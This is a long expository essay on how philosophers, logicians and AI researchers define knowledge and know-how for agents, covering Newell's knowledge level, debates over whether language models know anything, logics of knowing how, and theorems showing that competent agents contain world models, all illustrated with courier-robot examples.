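The definition doesn't specify how the agent stores what it knows. Newell thought no finite list could be the knowledge itself. A chess player who wants to win can respond to any number of truths about one position, such as whether the queen can take the pawn now, on the next move, or if the bishop moved. Written out in full, the player's knowledge would be an endless table of which actions serve which goals in which circumstances. A real system has to generate the entries as it needs them, so it needs both stored symbols and processes that work on them. The fact robot has the symbols, but no process that uses them to choose a movement.

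On this view an agent also knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, which is not true of people. Newell accepted this because he regarded the knowledge level as an approximation. It works well for predicting that someone can find the bedroom in their own house, but badly for predicting whether they will remember a phone number they have just looked up. He also thought the knowledge level often gives no prediction. In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides the rival her lover would have to marry, and she signals to him which one to open. Someone who knew all her goals and everything she knows couldn't predict which door she would choose, because her goals conflict.

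Newell rejected filling such gaps by assigning the princess a utility for every outcome in every situation. If the observer writes down a preference to match each choice, the choices no longer follow from what the agent knows about its surroundings. As in Howard's case, the goal is fitted to the action afterwards.

While nothing changes, an observer can predict the stored-value courier robot and the planning one equally well by assuming that each wants the parcel and knows that red opens the door. By Newell's definition, they therefore have the same knowledge. After the customer cancels, that description still predicts what the planning robot does, but not what the stored-value robot does. The observer has to look at the program to explain why the stored-value robot gives up after exactly 28 wasted presses, because supposing that it hasn't heard about the cancellation doesn't explain that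 number. So a knowledge-level description distinguishes the two robots only when their behaviour differs, because it then stops working for one of them.

Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) built on this idea in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, defining general intelligence as the ability to approximate an ideal knowledge-level system across a broad enough range of goals and knowledge. By that standard, the stored-value robot falls short because it keeps pressing when its goal changes, even though it is flawless at its one task.

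Newell's definition makes all knowledge instrumental, since each entry in the endless table links an action to a goal. It also makes goals a precondition of knowledge. Newell wrote that if nobody could treat a system as rational, it was unclear in what sense the system could know anything. The definition therefore rules out a system that knows everything about the world but has no goals. That conclusion is strong enough to justify first checking whether the definition fits cases in which knowledge goes unused.

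### Knowledge that nobody uses

In a 2021 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint tried to define knowledge in purely physical terms. One candidate was mutual information, a measure of how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. Flint rejected it because, under this definition, a video camera that records everything would know more than a person who understands what is going on.

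*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021) considers a definition much closer to Newell's, on which knowledge is whatever produces effective action towards a goal. To make this testable, Flint imagined a go-kart that uses a camera to work out the shape of the next bend. Just as the kart enters a right-hand bend, someone freezes the world and replaces the bend with a left-hand one. The kart takes the new bend badly, and worse than if it had approached it normally, because it had already committed to turning right. The swap makes no difference to a simpler kart that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. Flint proposed "kidnapping" an agent into many similar surroundings and measuring how much worse it does there than if it had been there from the start. The bigger the loss, the more the agent had learned about its old surroundings.

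An agent that acts on what it has learned relies on the world being that way and loses more if it is not, even though people usually think of knowledge as making them more flexible. The test also excludes recordings like the camera's. If the simple kart carried a recorder that stored every reading from its sensors, it would still drive the same way after the swap, so the recording wouldn't count as knowledge.

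If we secretly moved the three courier robots to a building with the opposite wiring, the planning robot and the stored-value robot would both do worse than robots that had learned there. The fact robot would stand still in either building. So the test shows that both working robots have learned something about their surroundings, but it doesn't distinguish a stored value from a world model.

Flint then gave a counterexample in which a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, so by the test the crew had accumulated no knowledge. Yet anyone who had gone aboard would have said that the map contained knowledge. Flint concluded that the definition was incomplete.

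A natural repair is to ask what someone *could* do with the map. One reader of the post suggested that a map contains knowledge of the coast for a given helmsman to the extent that he can steer by looking at the map instead of the coast. Ten thousand hours of film shot from ships would also contain knowledge of the coast, but to a lesser degree, because he would have to work through the film before he could steer by it. Newell could accept much of this, since he too described knowledge as a potential for action. But unlike Newell's definition, the proposal lets the map hold knowledge without having goals, because someone with goals might use it. The proposal also has difficulty with a helmsman who is sailing somewhere else, since he could use the map only if his goal changed.

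The sunken map example is also relevant to AI. The discussion of Flint's posts described a robot vacuum cleaner that turns out to be building a model of human psychology. Its owner would have good reason to worry before it ever acted on the model. Under a definition that recognises knowledge only in action, the owner would identify the danger too late. For detecting such dangers, it is better to say that a system can have declarative knowledge it does not use, and to keep "instrumental knowledge" for what guides its choice of means.

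### Do language models have instrumental knowledge?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul ask in what sense such a model knows anything. They grant it "instrumental knowledge", a term they use in their own way to mean knowledge of true propositions that a system has by virtue of its abilities. A model has this knowledge if, with next-token prediction as its instrument, it can handle a wide range of the tasks people set it and give answers that are mostly relevant and close to the truth.

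They explain how prediction could produce such abilities. Much internet text contains tasks with their solutions. For example, the abbreviation "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") often comes before a summary. A model that infers which task a passage contains, and adjusts its predictions accordingly, will predict the next words better than one that only follows the rules of grammar.

Yildirim and Paul contrast this with "worldly knowledge", which people get by using a world model. For example, people know that it's easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball because they grasp how objects move and respond to forces. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered which was easier ten times out of ten, but when Yildirim and Paul asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it was wrong eight times out of ten. They suggest that it may have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded, which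 would work less well for rarer phrases.

They allowed that language models might have worldly knowledge. Predicting text well is closely related to compressing it, and a compact model of the world that people write about would help with both. They called it a "leap of faith" to suppose that training on ordinary text produces such a model, though a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello had learned to encode the state of the board. They guessed that language models would acquire partial worldly knowledge, in as much detail as the training tasks rewarded.

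Goddu, Noë and Thompson replied in 2024 in *LLMs don't know anything*. They object to the term "instrumental knowledge" because it normally means an understanding of how outcomes depend on one's own actions, as when an animal learns what pressing a lever brings. Dickinson's criteria for goal-directed action belong to this tradition. Goddu and colleagues also deny that prediction could ever supply such knowledge. Someone who sees coloured lights appear on a wall repeatedly in the order green, yellow, red can predict that green will follow red, but may have no idea that a traffic light outside produces the colours, or what would change them.

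Goddu and colleagues' remaining objection is that a language model is a tool. They argue that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic, because the knowledge belongs to the people who use these tools for their own goals. Yildirim and Paul admitted to one leap of faith, but Goddu and colleagues count three: that a model of something could become the thing it models, that finding statistical patterns could yield causal knowledge, and that language models are agents.

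### What remains once the terms are settled

The critics have the better case about the word "instrumental". Psychologists already had an established use for it, and a system can answer well without knowing what any of its actions brings about. Calling what Yildirim and Paul describe "task competence" instead would require no change to their account of how models work.

The two sides would still disagree about whether a system can learn what actions cause by learning to predict. The traffic light shows why it might not. Suppose that in one world the green light going off triggers the yellow, and in another a timer controls both. A person watching the lights would see the same sequence in both worlds, however long they watched. They could tell the worlds apart only if someone interfered, say by unscrewing the green bulb.

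This limits what can be learned from passive observation, but text, unlike the lights on a wall, includes many reports of people intervening and of what happened next. A model that learns to predict how a repair manual continues is learning from records of interventions, even if it has never intervened itself, much as the planning robot learned from the electrician's demonstration. So the claim that no amount of prediction could be enough seems too strong. Developers also fine-tune many models by reinforcement learning, which isn't passive observation because the reward depends on the model's own outputs.

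Goddu and colleagues could answer that people understand such reports only because they already know what it is to make something happen. They cite evidence that children's concept of a cause develops from experience of goal-directed action. But that evidence covers other people's actions as well as the child's own, and it concerns only how humans acquire the concept, which leaves open whether there is another way. Experiments can test what particular models have learned about causes.

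The argument about tools is harder to settle by experiment. The courier robot is a tool too, since it fetches other people's parcels, but it still chooses a button because of what the button does. A goal can belong to an agent because it started with the agent or because it controls the agent's choices. The robot's goal came from a customer but controls the robot's choices, which is all that the definition used so far requires for instrumental knowledge. Goddu and colleagues seem to require more, because they describe human learning as making the differences that we need and want to make as living, social beings. If knowledge requires such needs, success at a task could never show that a machine has it, and the dispute is about what knowledge is.

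They have a strong point about systems trained only to predict. Training rewards such a system for matching the text, not for the effects of its words. It may complete the sentence "To open the door, press the…" with "red" because that is the usual next word, and it would do so even if nobody wanted the door open. It could then hold the fact that red opens the door without using it as a means to anything. In that respect it is like the sunken map, although it can also answer questions.

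### Belief, justification and tacit knowledge

Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Yildirim and Paul's definition of instrumental knowledge keeps the truth requirement but replaces belief and justification with abilities. In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) apply the traditional definition and find that language models fail it because they lack belief, justification and the ability to evaluate truth. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reliability can stand in for justification. Some hold that a person knows something if the belief came from a reliable source or process, while others hold that the person must also be able to see why the belief is likely to be true, a stricter test that a reliable model could still fail.

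*Defining Knowledge* (2024) reviews five other definitions of knowledge from philosophy and works out what each would mean for a language model. The simplest, from Crispin Sartwell, is that knowledge is just true belief, so a model could know something without any justification for it. The paper also reports a survey that asked about a hundred philosophers and computer scientists which definitions they preferred and whether language models know anything. It makes sense to ask both questions together, because two experts who agree about everything a model does may still disagree about whether it knows anything if only one of them requires justification.

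The remaining condition is belief, which both Sartwell and the traditional definition require. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that the way people ordinarily talk about what a chatbot believes, knows or wants gives some reason to credit it with these states, as long as the states are understood undemandingly and other evidence can override the attribution. A model that reliably gives the right answer may already have beliefs if the standard for belief is low enough. Requiring a belief to also guide the choice of means to an end would be closer to what Goddu and colleagues asked for.

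*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) starts from two extremes. At one, an old-fashioned expert system has explicit knowledge because it answers by looking up a stored statement such as "Paris is the capital of France". At the other, a system merely conforms to a rule, meaning that its behaviour matches the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs may conform both to a rule about pointy and floppy ears and to one about pupil shape. Testing it on a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils could show which rule fits better, but not what produces its answers, so it helps to look inside the network as well.

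Budding places tacit knowledge, a notion that the philosopher Martin Davies worked out in 1990, between these extremes. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it contains no statement of the rule but has an internal structure that causes the behaviour the rule describes. Davies set three constraints: the system's internal states must be describable as representing things, its processing must be sensitive to the structure of those states, and the cases that fall under one rule must share an internal cause. Davies doubted that neural networks could meet these constraints. Budding argues that modern language models can, and that preliminary evidence suggests some do. In one experiment, researchers changed a model's internal representation to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model's output then also described people passing the Brandenburg Gate on their walk to the tower. The single change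 altered several related answers, as would be expected if they shared a cause.

Some philosophers object to calling this knowledge. To know what the capital of France is, a person needs some idea of what a country and a capital are, and, as Budding acknowledges, a tacit state may involve no such concepts. Even if we drop the word "knowledge", we can still check whether an agent's choices and answers share an internal cause. The planning robot has such a cause, its figure of 0.9 for the red button, while the stored-value robot has no such figure. If an engineer lowered the figure to 0.1, both the planning robot's choice and its answers about red could change.

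Tacit knowledge in this sense need not be instrumental, because the behaviour it causes need not serve a goal. Suppose the edited model told everyone that the Eiffel Tower was in Berlin, but still bought a ticket to Paris when a user asked it to book a trip to see the tower. It would then be much like the fact robot, whose corrected list did not change what it did.

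## Logical definitions of knowing how to reach a goal

Before setting off, a robot that plans its own errands must work out whether it already knows how to reach its goal or needs more information first. That requires a definition of "knows how" that it can compute with. Logicians and AI researchers have proposed several definitions since 1969, and most treat know-how as knowledge about plans.

### Having a key and knowing a combination

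McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would act only after proving that a strategy achieved its goal, an idea McCarthy had first put forward as the "advice taker". One of their examples was a rule for opening a safe. If the safe has a key, the rule is easy to write. A person who is at the safe and has a key that fits can open it with the key. If the safe has a combination, say 34125, it's unclear what "having" the combination would mean, but the rule doesn't need that condition, because anyone who dials 34125 opens the safe, whether or not they expected to.

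So in one sense, anyone who can turn the dial can open any combination safe. McCarthy and Hayes noticed the same ambiguity with the President's secret telephone number. We say that a man can't dial it because he doesn't know it, but he could dial those particular digits.

They dealt with this by asking whether a strategy is *feasible* for a person. Someone who may not know a safe's combination can't feasibly follow the strategy "Dial the combination", but can follow "Dial what you think the combination is", which may not work. If the person's idea of the combination equals the actual combination, the person knows it, and the program can prove that the person can open the safe.

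The drawback was that this approach needed a separate "idea of" function for combinations, another for telephone numbers, and so on. One general function wouldn't work because the logic allowed any term to be replaced with an equal one. If John's telephone number is 3217580, then "Mary's idea of John's number" would equal "Mary's idea of 3217580", and since Mary understands the number 3217580, the program would conclude that she knows John's number.

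### Knowing what action to take

*Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, 1985) avoided this problem by using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and an agent knows something if it is true in every world compatible with the agent's knowledge. The expression "34125" refers to the same number in every world, so philosophers call it a rigid designator. Unless the agent knows the safe's combination, "the combination of this safe" refers to different numbers in different worlds compatible with the agent's knowledge.

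Moore's thesis was that the knowledge an action requires is simply knowledge of what action to take. In the simplest case, an agent can achieve a goal P by performing an action ACT if:

*there is some action x such that the agent knows that x is ACT and that performing ACT will bring about P.*

The words "there is some action x" come before "the agent knows", so the agent must have this knowledge about a particular action. Someone who knows only that dialling the combination would open the safe doesn't qualify, because she doesn't know which string of digits is the combination. Moore proved from this condition that anyone who knows the combination can open the safe.

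With a general condition like this, engineers don't have to list what an agent must know for each action. Moore gave the example of telling a robot to move "my favorite block" back to its original position. The robot has to know which block and which position, because otherwise it doesn't know which action the command describes.

The condition is too strict for plans in which the agent learns something along the way. If the combination is on a piece of paper, she doesn't know at the start which digits she will dial. Moore therefore added that an agent also qualifies if she knows what to do first and knows that doing it will put her in a position to achieve the goal by the rest of the plan. *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (2000) extends this idea to plans with loops, such as trying one key after another until the door opens.

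### A safe with three possible combinations

Suppose the courier robot's parcel is in a safe, and the robot knows that the combination is 111, 222 or 333, so there are three possible worlds. Wrong attempts do no harm, and once the safe is open, further dialling doesn't close it.

| What the robot dials | If the combination is 111 | If it is 222 | If it is 333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Opens | Stays shut | Stays shut |
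| 222 | Stays shut | Opens | Stays shut |
| 333 | Stays shut | Stays shut | Opens |
| 111, then 222, then 333 | Opens | Opens | Opens |

If the robot has time for only one number, the last row isn't available. Every column still contains an "Opens", so the robot knows that some number will work. But none of the first three rows has "Opens" all the way across. Writing σ for a sequence of actions and w for a possible world, we can state the two conditions like this:

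- In each possible world, some sequence opens the safe: ∀w ∃σ (σ opens the safe in w)
- Some one sequence opens the safe in every possible world: ∃σ ∀w (σ opens the safe in w)

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The two formulas differ only in the order of these symbols. In the first, the choice of sequence may depend on the world. The robot can't see which world it is in, so only the second formula amounts to knowing how to open the safe.

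If the robot has time to dial three numbers, it can use the sequence in the last row, which works in every world. The robot therefore knows how to open the safe without knowing the combination. In Moore's terms, it can open the safe by trying all three numbers but not by dialling the combination, because it knows which action "trying all three numbers" refers to but not which action "dialling the combination" refers to. If it doesn't watch the door as it dials, it still won't know the combination afterwards.

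A five-digit safe has 100,000 possible combinations, so trying them all at ten seconds each would take more than eleven days. By this definition, a robot that knows nothing about the combination still knows how to open the safe, because the definition ignores the time and other resources a plan requires. That seems right if the robot can wait, but it is unhelpful to a customer who wants the parcel today.

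### Wang's logic of plans that cannot fail

The logician Yanjing Wang developed this idea into a full logic in *A logic of goal-directed knowing how* (2016). Wang begins with two reasons not to equate know-how with ability. A chef who has run out of sugar still knows how to bake a cake, even though he can't bake one now, and someone can win the lottery without knowing how to win it.

The chef's case suggests that know-how comes with unstated conditions. A resident of Amsterdam may say that he knows how to get to the airport, then take it back when he hears that a strike has stopped all public transport. Wang makes the condition explicit by writing Kh(ψ, φ) for "the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ". To exclude success by luck, Wang borrows from conformant planning, a branch of AI that looks for plans that work without being changed along the way, even when the starting point is uncertain.

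The agent's knowledge of its own actions takes the form of a map, in which arrows labelled with actions lead from state to state. An action with an uncertain result has several arrows. Kh(ψ, φ) is true if:

*there is one sequence of actions that, from every state satisfying ψ, the agent can always carry through and that always ends in a state satisfying φ.*

The agent must always be able to carry the sequence through, because a plan that reaches the goal whenever it is completed can still fail partway. Suppose a lift may stop at either the first or the second floor, and only the second floor has a door to the depot. Whenever the robot completes the plan "take the lift, then go through the door", it ends up in the depot. But it may get stuck on the first floor, so it doesn't know how to reach the depot.

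Wang also describes a doctor with two medicines for a symptom that has two possible causes. Each medicine cures the patient if the symptom has a different one of the causes, and kills the patient otherwise. The doctor could cure the patient if someone told her the cause, but given only the symptom, she doesn't know how. Unlike the robot at the safe, she can't try each option in turn, because a wrong first attempt is fatal.

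The most important axiom, which Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, had already stated in an earlier version of the logic, concerns composition:

Kh(p, r) ∧ Kh(r, q) → Kh(p, q)

If an agent knows how to get from p to r and from r to q, it knows how to get from p to q, because it can join the two plans. The first plan works from every p-state and always ends in some r-state. The second works from every r-state, so it doesn't matter which one the first plan ends in. For example, a robot that knows how to get from the lobby to the safe, and how to open the safe once it is there, knows how to open the safe starting from the lobby.

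An agent that knows q and knows r also knows "q and r", but know-how doesn't always combine this way. A robot with one coin may know how to buy tea and how to buy coffee without knowing how to buy both. Wang's logic correctly blocks the inference from knowing how to do each to knowing how to do both.

Wang proved that a short list of axioms yields every valid principle of the logic, and that a computer can always determine whether a formula is valid. *Knowing How to Plan* (Li and Wang, 2021) uses a logic of this kind to find plans whose goals involve know-how. For example, a robot might look for a way to store the parcel so that a thief would not know how to get it. Li and Wang's algorithm checks such formulas in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the size of the model.

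### What a group knows how to do

*Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) extends know-how to groups. It starts with a traveller at a fork, who reads on a sign that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. A strategy for reaching prosperity exists, and she knows that it exists, but she doesn't know how to reach prosperity because she can't tell which road is which. The paper's logic has a separate operator for each of these three claims.

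A group in this logic pools its members' knowledge. Suppose the safe's combination is 333 and there is time for only one attempt. One robot has ruled out 111 and another has ruled out 222. Neither robot alone knows how to open the safe, but together they do, because only 333 is left.

Agents who join forces may still not know how to reach a goal, even when another group with equal power does. Naumov and Tao show this with three agents, a, b and c, who vote on whether to go left or right. Any two of them can decide the vote, and going right would reach the goal. Even after pooling what they know, a and b can't tell this situation from one in which they would have to go left, so they know that they have a winning strategy but not which one it is. Agents b and c are also unsure which of two situations they are in, but they know how to reach the goal because going right works in both.

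One axiom, that a group always knows when it doesn't know how to do something, is less convincing. A robot that is sure the combination is 111, when it is 222, doesn't know how to open the safe in one attempt and is unaware of this. Moore left the corresponding principle for facts out of his theory for this reason.

Knowing how to reach a goal can also depend on remembering earlier choices. Naumov and Tao consider an agent who must repeat her first choice, left or right, to reach her goal. If she forgets what she chose, she no longer knows how to continue, even though she could have planned both moves in advance.

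### Which parts of know-how the definitions capture

These definitions are largely intellectualist. Moore's condition has the same form as Stanley and Williamson's analysis, in which an agent knows how to do something if there is some way of doing it that the agent knows to be a way of doing it. Wang doesn't try to settle the philosophical debate, and the definition of Kh contains no separate "knows that". But the definition relies on a map made up of facts about where each action leads, so knowing how to reach a goal is still knowledge about plans.

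The reduction does not cover the simplest actions. Moore requires the agent to have a description of the action that it can execute, as a computer executes a program. His logic explains how knowing a combination becomes knowing how to open a safe, but he assumes that anyone who knows a number can dial it. Pavese makes a similar assumption about elementary operations.

It also assumes that agents draw every valid conclusion from what they know, a simplification Moore compares to ignoring friction in physics. The rules of chess determine the best strategy, so such an agent would know how to play perfectly as soon as it learned the rules. Human know-how is far from this, as Ryle's example of the poor player shows. McCarthy and Hayes had already distinguished three meanings of "can" for a program: that a suitable subroutine exists, that the program could check a proof that the subroutine works,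 or that the program's usual methods would find the subroutine. The third matters most for a robot with a deadline.

In the book chapter *Know-How*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh objects to the whole approach, arguing that the reduction suits agents that plan everything in advance but not agents that mostly react to a changing world. On his account, an agent knows how to achieve something if it can bring it about through its actions, choosing each one as events unfold. For example, a sailor may head for the equator and set his sails according to the wind he finds there. Such an agent needs no written plan, although its beliefs still guide its choices. This definition allows for skills that an agent couldn't state, and it seems to describe most robots better.

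Singh still requires the agent to be able to force the outcome. The courier robot can't do that at its original door, where the red button works nine times in ten. Even if it could press the button ten times, with the same independent chance of success each time, there would be a one in ten billion chance that every press failed. By Wang's definition, the robot therefore doesn't know how to open the door. Wang leaves probability for later work. McCarthy and Hayes doubted that a program would usually have the probabilities it needed, and suggested rules about what *normally* happens instead.

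The logic only partly captures degrees of skill. Wang suggests that one person knows better than another how to swim if she can do it in more hostile conditions, which in the logic means a weaker condition ψ. This would rank a swimmer who can cope with waves above one who needs a calm pool, but it wouldn't distinguish two people who can both cross the pool, one gracefully and the other barely. Wang accepts that swimming isn't a typical case for a logic about reaching goals.

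The definitions also don't require the agent's actions to make a difference. Under Naumov and Tao's axioms, a group that knows an outcome is unavoidable counts as knowing how to achieve it. Singh notes that, under his definition of ability, an agent can also bring about the return of Halley's comet. Meeting these definitions therefore isn't enough for instrumental knowledge. The planning robot compares each press with staying put, so it would detect that its actions didn't affect the comet.

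Wang calls this know-how "goal-directed", but the goal is only the condition φ. The same map may show that a robot knows how to open the safe, how to keep it shut and how to flood the room, whether or not it would ever do any of these things. A system without goals could therefore know how to achieve many things by Wang's definition, whereas Newell's definition ruled out knowledge in such a system.

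## Theorems on whether competent agents must contain a world model

Moore and Wang both describe an agent that knows where its actions lead. The stored-value robot manages one door without that knowledge, but it's harder to see how an agent could reach a wide range of goals without a world model. Since 2025, several researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, anyone who studies such an agent's choices can work out how its world behaves. These proofs don't establish whether the agent itself *knows* how its world behaves.

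### Brooks and the good regulator

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that AI could do without internal models. *General agents contain world models* summarises his view as being that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from agents that keep sensing and acting without learning explicit representations. For example, a robot that can see whether a door is open doesn't need a stored description of the door, which might be out of date. Engineers also had a practical reason to agree with Brooks, since accurate models of complicated environments are hard to learn and planning with an inaccurate model leads to bad plans.

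Later agents without a separate model for planning learned to handle many different tasks, which seems to support him. But in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out that his argument leaves room for implicit world models, which no engineer designed but which the agent's learned behaviour depends on.

The opposite view had support from a famous theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat does with room temperature. According to *General agents contain world models*, the proof shows much less than the title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy,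 meaning it always responds to the same situation in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model because it assigns an action to each situation.

A policy can pass the theorem's test by assigning the same action to every situation. If red is the best button at every door, "always press red" passes but contains no prediction about any door. Nayebi (2026) also describes this problem in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, and notes that such policies can be good enough for immediate control but fail when a task requires the agent to coordinate several steps.

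### Goals that work as bets

Richens, Abel and colleagues set a stricter standard in *General agents need world models*, a 2025 conference paper that they later retitled *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an estimate of every transition probability, which is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in, and the transition probabilities never change. It can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake, unlike in Wang's example of the doctor with two medicines.

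A goal in this setting is a condition that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and a goal can offer a choice between sequences. The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time. The theorem's only assumption about how the agent works inside is that it doesn't choose at random.

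The proof is a method for extracting the probabilities by giving the agent carefully chosen goals. Suppose the courier robot's door swings shut after each press, and an observer wants to find out, purely from the robot's behaviour, how often the red button opens it. She offers the robot two ways to succeed:

- Turn left, then press red ten times, with the door opening at most k times.
- Turn right, then press red ten times, with the door opening more than k times.

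Once the robot turns, it is committed to one alternative and can't influence how often the door opens. Its best choice is therefore the likelier alternative, and the direction it turns reveals which one that is.

The red button opens the door with probability 0.9. The chance of at most eight openings in ten presses is 0.26, and the chance of at most nine is 0.65. A perfect robot therefore turns right when k is 8 or less and left when k is 9 or 10. The observer raises k one step at a time until the robot switches, then divides that k by the number of presses, which gives 9/10, or 0.9. With the blue button, which works with probability 0.2, the robot would switch at k = 2.

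The estimate is less exact if the robot is imperfect. If δ = 0.5, the robot may choose the less likely alternative if it is at least half as likely as the other. When k is 9, the chances are 0.65 and 0.35, so the robot may turn either way. When k is 8 or 10, it must choose the more likely alternative. The observer therefore finds a switching point of 9 or 10 and estimates the probability as 0.9 or 1. She can recover the whole world model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

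### How accurate the recovered model is

If P̂ is the observer's estimate of the true probability P, the theorem guarantees that:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose P = 0.5 and n = 101. A depth of 101 allows 50 attempts, because the opening move takes one sub-goal and each attempt takes two (performing the action and getting a certain result). For an agent with δ = 0, the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. For an agent with δ = 0.5, it is at most √(0.5/50), or 0.10.

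Competence at longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 only has to succeed a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it does so at depth 1,001, the error is again at most about 0.07.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of jamming the door, then at n = 101 and δ = 0 the error could be as large as 0.0045, more than four times the probability. An agent could meet the standard while acting as if the door never jammed, so the theorem doesn't ensure that a competent agent has information about rare accidents.

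The figure of 0.10 also depends on the agent never choosing at random. A robot that tossed a coin to choose which way to turn would succeed half the time. That is always at least half the best achievable chance, so the robot would meet the δ = 0.5 standard on these goals, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that if δ is below one half, an observer can still recover the model from an agent that randomises, though with a larger error.

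### Agents with only immediate goals

A second theorem in *General agents contain world models* covers agents whose goals all concern the next step. A robot told to open the door with its next action only has to know that the red button is more likely to work than the other one. It would press red whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.2. The proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so even perfect performance on immediate goals places no limit on any single transition probability.

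An observer can still learn from such an agent's choices how the two probabilities compare. If a perfect agent presses red, blue can't be the better button. But either probability, taken alone, could still be anything from 0 to 1.

### An experiment on agents with known models

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement through it, then gave them either-or goals of various depths. None of the agents met the theorem's standard, because each failed completely at some goals, but the method still worked fairly well. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least-trained agents at the shallowest depth and 0.031 for the most-trained agents at the greatest depth.

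Deeper goals reduced the least-trained agents' average error only slightly, from 0.171 to 0.155, because longer questioning can't extract accuracy that an agent lacks.

Each of these agents had learned an explicit model and used it to plan, although the recovery method used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent known to have one, even when the agent breaks the theorem's assumptions. It doesn't test whether agents without an explicit model acquire an implicit one.

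### What a policy for one reward reveals

Harwood and colleagues ask how much an observer could learn from an agent whose only aim is to collect as much reward as possible. The reward depends on the state and must differ between at least two states. The agent sees the state and always takes the same action in a given state. The observer starts by treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal.

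In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ possible policies, or about a million. Harwood and colleagues prove that each is optimal in an equal share of possible worlds. This is because any world where one policy is best can be turned into a world where a second policy is best, by swapping the effects of the two policies' actions in every state where they differ. The second policy then does exactly what the first did before. Each world where the first policy is best is thus paired with one where the second is best. Ties between policies are too rare to affect the calculation.

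Finding out which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible worlds to about a millionth of what they were. Each bit of information halves the possibilities, so the observer gains

|S| · log₂|A| = 10 × 2 = 20 bits

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The result holds even when the agent cares only about the next step, as long as it might start in any state. This is consistent with the theorem about immediate goals, because a comparison between actions counts as information here.

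Twenty bits make a very incomplete world model, since describing a world of this size takes 360 independent probabilities. Writing the policy down also takes exactly 20 bits, two for each of the ten states. Even "take the first action everywhere" carries the full 20 bits, because it singles out the worlds in which the first action is best everywhere. Policies of this sort caused trouble for the good regulator theorem. The observer learns 20 bits from this one only because she already knows that it is optimal, and she would learn nothing about a machine's world just from seeing the machine repeat one action.

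### When the agent can't see everything

Real robots rarely see the whole state of their surroundings. For instance, a door may be bolted on the far side. *General agents contain world models* leaves open what an agent must learn about such hidden facts, and several researchers studied this question in 2026.

In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav consider environments that the agent sees only in part (POMDPs) and that can be reset to their starting point. They show that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must implicitly encode a model that predicts its observations. Resets let an observer recreate the same history and question the agent about it repeatedly. The resets don't have to be exact. Accepting a situation close to the original adds a small error but greatly reduces the number of trials.

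Nayebi's theorems require only that the agent does well on average. One of them concerns memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the door ahead will probably open in one and probably stay shut in the other. An agent that bets well in both must remember something about how it got there. Nayebi also shows that simple bets on whether something will happen don't reveal its probability, because an agent would bet on the door opening whether the chance was 0.6 or 0.9. An observer can find the probability by offering the agent a choice between betting on the door and entering a lottery, and varying the lottery's odds.

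Cifuentes obtains a stranger result by keeping the goals about the true state of the world, even when the agent can't see it. The original theorem then holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent only has to make the right first move. After that it can act at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually press red in the right place the required number of times, possibly without ever finding out that it has achieved its goal. The result would not hold if the goals were about what the agent observes, because an agent in a world where everything looks the same could then be optimal without any information about the transition probabilities.

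### From information to knowledge

Cifuentes's wandering agent shows how little skill an agent needs for the proof's goals. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 attempts at each combination and k running from 0 to 49, there are 100,000 either-or goals. An engineer could give a robot a table of the correct first move for each goal and program it to wander at random afterwards. The robot would do as well as possible on every goal the proof uses, and an observer could estimate all 2,000 transition probabilities from its first moves.

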